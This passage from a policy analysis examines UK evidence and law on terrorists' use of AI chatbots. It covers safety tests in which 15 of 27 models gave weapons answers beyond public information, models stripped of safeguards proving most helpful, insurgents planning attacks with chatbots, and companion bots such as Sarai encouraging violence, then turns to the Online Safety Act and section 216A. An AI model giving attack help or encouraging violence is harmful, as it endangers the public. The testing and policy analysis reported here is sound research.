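An attacker gains from a model's answer only if the answer is right, he did not already know it, he could not have found it as easily elsewhere, and he has the skill and materials to act on it. Showing that a model will answer is therefore not enough to show that an attacker would gain anything. None of the tests described above measured the gain directly, which would require giving comparable people the same task, some with a model and some without, and comparing how far they got.

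For its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism ran automated web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded each model's answer against the results, as *Guardrails Under Test* explains. On this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. This finding counters the objection that everything is on Google already, but the pilot compared only texts and did not test whether people make more progress with a model than without one.

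*Guardrails Under Test* also replies that sceptics picture a single decisive answer that enables someone to build a bomb. A chatbot might instead correct a small mistake one day and settle a doubt the next, and this help would add up over a long exchange. This is a plausible account of how a lone attacker might benefit, but the pilot's figures cannot support it because the pilot asked each question once and allowed no conversation.

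Speed may matter more than the phrase "wasn't new" suggests. Someone who spends weeks on research may lose interest, or his family or the police may notice. Asking a chatbot is also safer than asking an expert who may inform on him. Hall wrote in 2025 that a chatbot could replace a specialist human contact. But he expected gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic", according to Computer Weekly, and thought they would matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups.

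The best evidence that chatbots have actually helped terrorists has come from organised groups. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, published a study of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. The study drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*. ADF Magazine quotes one of them as saying of AI, "We used it a lot." The groups had set up specialised units and internal training, and they used several commercial chatbots to plan attacks and solve problems with weapons.

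Islamic State West Africa Province wanted its fighters to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles, as in a film, and asked AI how to do it. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. According to Ingram, they went on to take the base. Judging by the deaths in training, the advice was poor, but the group did something that, on this account, it had not known how to do before.

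The study relies on what former members remembered and were willing to tell. They described an armed insurgency with mechanics, training grounds and spare manpower, so the study offers little evidence about a teenager acting alone in Britain. Juelich also wrote that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. By December, Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, was describing AI as part of the group's combat and day-to-day operations.

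Sceptics had good grounds for caution before this study appeared. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) found that terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt generative AI and mainly used it to improve existing activities. In May 2026, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, also in CTC Sentinel, accepted that AI could make terrorists more efficient but found limited evidence that it significantly enhanced their operational capability. Juelich's interviews weaken that last finding but do not overturn the broader view that AI will lower barriers without transforming terrorism overnight, which Subrahmanian (2026) shares in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*.

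The fear that chatbots can give attackers practical help is therefore well founded, at least in its modest form. Attackers use chatbots, the main commercial models can produce workable plans, and at least one violent movement appears to have fought better as a result. Nobody has yet shown that a lone attacker in a country like Britain succeeded only because of a chatbot.

### Whether chatbots radicalise people

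Little new evidence on radicalisation has emerged since the Chail case. Allen considers it the only confirmed case in which a chatbot helped someone radicalise himself towards violence, and mentions a French case, then before the courts, that suggests the same. "Confirmed" is too strong, since the judge made no finding on Sarai's influence.

Allen was also unconvinced by one of Hall's main reasons for worrying. Hall had argued that the popularity of "sex-chatbots" was a warning that terrorist chatbots could create "a new radicalisation dynamic". Allen could not tell whether he meant products made for sex, which are a fairly small market, or the much larger number of people who form romantic attachments to an AI. Either way, he thought Hall was moving from one disturbing possibility to a worse one with much less evidence behind it. Hall's comparison does show that people can become attached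 to a machine and confide in it. But it is less obvious why someone would keep returning to a chatbot to be recruited than why a lonely person would open an app every night for affection.

Allen saw firmer grounds for concern in the language models that criminals have already built for fraud and hacking, since a capable terrorist group could presumably build one too. He also tried Character.AI. A bot modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola recommended an Australian neo-Nazi network as a place to start, and another praised the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement while disavowing violence. A third, named after the Christchurch attacker, talked nonsense about being a thermal camera from the future. Allen found no sign that real extremists had made any of them.

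The comparison with fraud is only partly helpful because a recruiter, unlike a fraudster, needs other people to use the tool he builds. Allen recognised that until such bots can seek people out in large numbers, each recruit has to find the bot and choose to keep talking to it. He concluded that terrorist chatbots were technically possible but not yet a widespread threat, and that Hall was right to warn about them and to ask whether the law needed reform.

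Most of the 2026 tests asked chatbots for attack plans, which does not show whether a chatbot can change someone's mind. A few researchers have begun to test for radicalisation itself. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, from the newsletter dpsorg, describes a benchmark that starts from messages like those a vulnerable user might send, develops them into conversations and evaluates the chatbot's replies. In November 2026, Jankowicz reported in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that the Christchurch Call Foundation, set up in response to the 2019 mosque murders, had tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalisation. Such tests can show whether a chatbot feeds a grievance it ought to question, but not what the grievance would have become without the chatbot, because the person in the conversation is simulated.

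An earlier ICCT analysis argued that the qualities that make AI good at radicalising people would also make it good at deradicalising them, for example by writing counter-messages in a style that suits the individual. If so, the overall effect of chatbots on extremism could be harmful, helpful or close to zero, and a handful of criminal cases will not show which.

The shortage of cases is some evidence that chatbots rarely encourage attacks. Police usually seize a person's devices after an attempted attack, and prosecutors and defence psychiatrists would be quick to look for messages like Sarai's. In several years of widespread chatbot use, many attackers have asked chatbots for information, but chatbots are known to have encouraged very few of them. However, this evidence covers only people who reached the point of violence. If Chail had grown steadily more extreme but stayed at home, nobody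 would have had a reason to read his conversations with Sarai.

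## How government, Parliament and civil liberties groups responded, 2025 and 2026

Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, replied to Hall on 11 December 2025, five months after his report appeared. In her *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025) she accepted seven of his ten recommendations, accepted two in part and rejected one. She did not say which group the AI recommendation belonged to.

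She wrote that existing terrorism law and the Serious Crime Act are generally sufficient where someone intends to use generative AI for terrorism. She recognised "some practical challenges" in applying these laws to upstream actors such as AI developers and data engineers. The Home Office was already considering how to legislate against these risks "as part of wider AI legislative plans", and she agreed to include Hall's recommendation in that work and to keep discussing the options with him.

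This committed her to very little. Hall had asked the government only to consider a new offence, so she could agree by promising to think about it. In her letter she gave no date and named no bill. She also left open whether the offence would concern hatred or terrorism, and whether possessing a program would be enough to commit it.

Her summary of the law is also more reassuring than Hall's, because it omits his finding that prosecutors could rarely if ever charge someone who trained a radicalising chatbot. "Practical challenges" suggests that the police would struggle to collect evidence, but in a closed loop nobody has committed a crime for them to investigate.

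No bill containing Hall's proposed offence had come to light by early December 2026. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme, included a National Security Bill with some online measures. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the bill would criminalise creating and sharing the most harmful violent material, including content that glorifies or normalises serious violence. That might affect a user who generates such material with a chatbot and posts it, but Hall's proposed offence concerned the program that produces the content.

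### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The government did more through the Online Safety Act. The Act requires action on a chatbot's words only if the service is of a kind it regulates and the words count as illegal content, and chatbots can fail either test.

Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the Act covers search services and user-to-user services, where people share content with one another. The Act has no separate category for chatbots. According to the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) by the Home Office and two other departments, a chatbot falls within the Act if it searches the live internet or lets users share content with each other, but not if it answers only from its underlying model and has no sharing function.

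The government had identified this after working with Ofcom, and the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) called it an "uneven application" of the Act. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Ofcom had indicated that AI-generated content was probably already covered. The two statements are compatible if Ofcom meant text or images that people generate and then post on a social network.

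Under this division, the Act probably covers Character.AI, because its users publish characters for other users to talk to. It probably doesn't cover a private companion like Sarai, unless the companion can also search the web. The Act is therefore weakest on private conversations with chatbots, where Hall saw the greatest danger.

Hall was also concerned about how a platform decides whether a bot's words are illegal when the bot has no state of mind to judge. Under the Act, the platform looks at the state of mind of a person who "may be assumed to control the bot". This works for an account that an Islamic State supporter has programmed to repost speeches, but badly for al-Adna, the recruiter bot on Character.AI, because the platform would have to pick the creator, the company or Hall himself as the controller and then guess what the controller intended.

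### The power in section 216A

On 2 March 2026 the government proposed an amendment to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots it did not cover. The amendment was to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was near the end of its passage through the House of Lords. The bill became law on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act, and the power in that section took effect the same day.

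Section 216A lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or the risk from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Priority offences are crimes that platforms must take active steps against, and they include terrorism offences. Ministers could give AI services the same duties over illegal content that social media and search companies already have. Ofcom could then demand information from AI services, order them to deal with terrorism content and fine them. The regulations could cover services based abroad and exempt some kinds of service altogether.

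The second purpose covers attack facilitation well, since ministers could require services to guard against requests for help with an attack. It is harder to apply to radicalisation, because a duty to deal with illegal content would not cover the closed-loop conversations in which Hall had found no offence.

Ministers may be able to get round this, because section 216A also lets them change the Act's definitions and any provision that mentions a bot. They could, for example, tell services to judge a chatbot's words as if a human had said them to the public. But they can use this power only to reduce harm from illegal content and priority offences. Someone could argue in court that ministers may not widen the category of illegal content and then use the wider category to justify the change, and the text does not settle the point.

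The section also applies only to internet services. No duty on a service provider would affect an open-weight model that someone downloads, strips of its safeguards and runs on a home computer. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, models altered in this way were the most likely to help.

### Why Hall thought the power too wide

Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, responded within a day. In *Round 2* (2026), he noted that future changes to the Online Safety Act would no longer need an Act of Parliament. Ministers would make them by statutory instrument, which each House approves in a single vote and cannot amend, so members who supported only some of a set of chatbot rules would have to accept or reject the whole set. Lawyers call a power to rewrite an Act in this way a Henry VIII power.

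He also doubted that Parliament would know enough to vote well, since it might have to rely on briefings from the government and lobby groups. Ofcom has the expertise to comment, but Hall thought it saw its job as carrying out rules, not arguing about what they should be. He did not rule out such powers, since technology changes quickly and Acts of Parliament take a long time, but he thought the safeguards were too weak for a power of this size.

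The government argued that it needed to act quickly after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill, and that it could not write detailed duties before it had the evidence. The *Delegated powers memorandum* describes the power as "appropriately constrained and predictable" because it allows duties that match or resemble existing ones. This is only partly convincing, because the section lists those duties as things the regulations may include, which does not stop ministers from going further. What limits ministers is the two purposes and the vote in each House.

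Hall distinguished section 216A from the offence he had discussed in 2025. The section does not make it a crime to possess or pass on an AI tool designed to produce illegal content. It appears intended to put duties on companies that provide AI services. A regulator enforcing such a duty need not prove that anyone had a terrorist purpose, which avoids the problem that defeated most of the prosecutions Hall imagined. But a person who builds a recruiting character on somebody else's website would face no penalty. The company would have to remove the character, and its creator could make another one elsewhere.

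Hall noticed, however, that the wording was so broad that ministers might be able to use it to create new offences. He suggested an amendment to rule this out, but Parliament did not adopt such an amendment. The final text prevents ministers from changing only the Online Safety Act's definition of harm. Ministers could therefore, at least in principle, create a chatbot offence without the detailed debate that Hall thought a difficult question of free expression deserved.

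The Act requires ministers to report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have laid draft regulations before then. No draft had become public by early December. In October, Woodhouse still described the Online Safety Act as covering user-to-user and search services.

### The ban on image generators

Parliament has gone further on child sexual abuse images by making the tools that generate them illegal. A footnote in Hall's March note cited this clause of the bill, which covered only those tools, and mentioned that he had considered the case for banning tools designed for terrorist content or racial hatred. The clause became law with the rest of the Act on 29 April 2026, together with a similar offence for tools that generate intimate images, and both offences apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026).

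Section 248 of the Act, which deals with chatbots, creates no offence. Clyde & Co describe the Act as making it an offence to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, but that description probably refers to the image generators. If Parliament had created such an offence for terrorist content, it would have gone a long way towards what Hall discussed.

Section 250 of the Act would also matter if Parliament ever adopted Hall's offence. Since 29 June 2026, it has made an organisation guilty of any crime that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the scope of their authority. If the head of a small AI firm told staff to build a program for stirring up hatred, for example, both the head and the firm would be guilty of Hall's offence. This would give the law some of the reach over technology companies that Hall wanted in 2024. The rule would not cover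 a company whose managers had merely been careless, and it exempts some conduct that takes place entirely abroad.

### Rules for children

In the same week of March, ministers sought a second power, to restrict children's access to internet services. Graham Smith, who writes about internet law, told Hall about it minutes after Hall published his first note. Hall published another the next day, *Another Software Update to Online Safety* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026), complaining that the government was "legislating at speed to allow itself to legislate at speed". As drafted, the power covered any internet service, including those the Online Safety Act does not regulate, and Hall could not tell whether this was deliberate. The final Act, also passed on 29 April, added procedural safeguards, according to DLA Piper (2026).

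Hall had some sympathy with the aim. He thought reducing children's exposure to terrorist content would lower their risk of becoming extremists, and he accepted that restricting chatbots could have the same effect. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship.

But Hall asked about people just above the age limit, since the argument for barring under-16s from chatbots might also apply to 17-year-olds and then to young adults. Chail was 19 when he went to Windsor, so a rule for under-16s would not have affected him. Hall also warned that an age limit works only if services obey it, or if Ofcom notices breaches and acts.

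A consultation on children's online lives ran until 26 May, and lawyers at Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to use their new powers on chatbots afterwards (*AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood, 2026). In June, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Prime Minister was about to announce curbs for under-16s that would extend to chatbots. On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible for digital policy, promised a new bill that would require technology companies to build protections into children's devices, chiefly to stop children from taking, sharing or seeing nude images (*Online Safety*, Hansard, 2026). Her statement did not mention chatbots or terrorism.

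The Crime and Policing Act also introduced youth diversion orders, which Hall had helped to shape. Mahmood described them as an alternative way of dealing with terrorism-related offending by people aged 21 and under, while protecting the public. The orders do not change the chatbot itself, but of everything enacted in 2026, they may be the measure most likely to help a teenager whom a chatbot has drawn into extremism, provided the police find out about him.

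### The missing reaction

No public comment on Hall's proposal for a crime of writing a hateful program has come to light from Liberty, Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch, Index on Censorship or Article 19. All five campaign on civil liberties or free expression and would be expected to have views on it. No comment from AI companies or their trade bodies has come to light either. This is probably because they had nothing definite to oppose. The proposal was one of ten recommendations in a long report, and neither the report nor the Home Secretary's reply included a draft of the offence.

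The criticism that did appear concerned ministers' powers. One critic, speaking to Tech Policy Press for *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, objected to the use of such wide-ranging powers for this purpose. Her objection is close to Hall's complaint about section 216A, but it doesn't show whether she would support his proposed offence. Woodhouse reports that organisations are divided more broadly over the Online Safety Act. Some believe it threatens free expression and privacy, while others believe it does too little about AI. Both groups could object to parts of a hatred-program offence, but neither should be counted as having taken a position on it.

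The fullest published case against new offences is still the one Hall made in 2025. By October 2026, his views on free speech were changing. At a festival in London that month, he said he was "these days, less tolerant of free speech" than many in his audience, because hostile states were exploiting it to undermine democracy in ways that led to terrorism. Lownie (2026), in *UK terror watchdog*, contrasts this with his earlier warnings against widening the definition of terrorism or tightening the law on glorifying it. The remark was about speech in general and does not show that he now wanted a chatbot offence.

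### Hall's last year

Hall's seventh annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026), came out on the day the two Acts became law. In *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, Mahmood (2026) promised to consider its recommendations carefully. Hall's executive summary does not mention AI. He was saving the subject for his final report, on the digital side of terrorism and counter-terrorism, because "slow law lags behind fast tech".

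Hall's proposed hatred-program offence raises problems he warned about in the April report. He was uneasy about terrorism offences "escaping the ranch", meaning that Parliament was copying them into ordinary criminal law. His example was a border security bill that adapted the offence of possessing material useful to a terrorist for use against people smugglers. Such offences punish people long before any harm occurs, and he pointed out that ordinary crime has no independent reviewer to watch how the police use them. The hatred-program offence would likewise punish someone for making a program that nobody had yet used. Because Hall wanted to keep it out of terrorism law, his successors would have no duty to report on it.

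In July he gave a speech in Manchester, published as the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Online Content or Online Emotion* (2026). He mainly argued that policy should target emotional manipulation instead of disinformation. A platform often cannot establish whether a post is true when it appears, and a true picture can mislead when presented out of context. He said that a post spreads to people who might act on it because of the anger it causes. He had met two young prisoners who had become involved in extreme right-wing terrorism as teenagers, and he thought that belonging and identity were what had mattered to both as isolated children.

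Hall mentioned chatbots only in passing, but his description of the danger fits them rather well. He quoted a former head of Europol, the EU's police agency, as saying that young people without a settled place in society are vulnerable to somebody who gives them attention and care. Chail got both from his chatbot, Sarai. The test might therefore suit companion apps better than one based on illegal words, because an app can make a user dependent without producing any illegal content.

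Hall's proposed remedy fits chatbots badly. He wanted to remove anonymity from people who manipulate emotions on a large scale, such as the unnamed owner of an X account with 385,000 followers. He reasoned that free speech protects what people say but does not entitle them to have a platform's algorithm spread it. A private chatbot has an audience of one and no algorithm spreading its words, and its user already knows it is an AI. Chail knew that Sarai was an AI and remained attached to it. Hall said there was an urgent need to work out when emotional manipulation is acceptable. A rule for chatbots would depend on the answer, because most companion apps are designed to make people fond of them.

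The government also commissioned Hall to review section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, the offence of encouraging terrorism. This matters for the closed loop because Hall could use the review to reconsider his reluctance to extend the offence to private communications. If he changed his mind, that would affect private conversations between people long before it affected chatbots, which would still lack a human speaker. The website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation still carried a request for views on section 1 after he had left, and no findings had come to light by early December 2026.

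Hall's final report was also unpublished. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's history of the office lists eight annual reports by him, but only seven are known to be in print. If the government takes as long to publish the final report as it took to publish the one containing his analysis of AI, his final comments on chatbots as reviewer may not appear until well into 2027.

Hall's successor, Rupert Jones, took up the post on 23 November 2026. Jones is a former Upper Tribunal judge who also sat on the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026), he called terrorism and state threats "an evolving area of the law" and promised due regard to "fairness and effectiveness, liberty and security", but did not mention AI.
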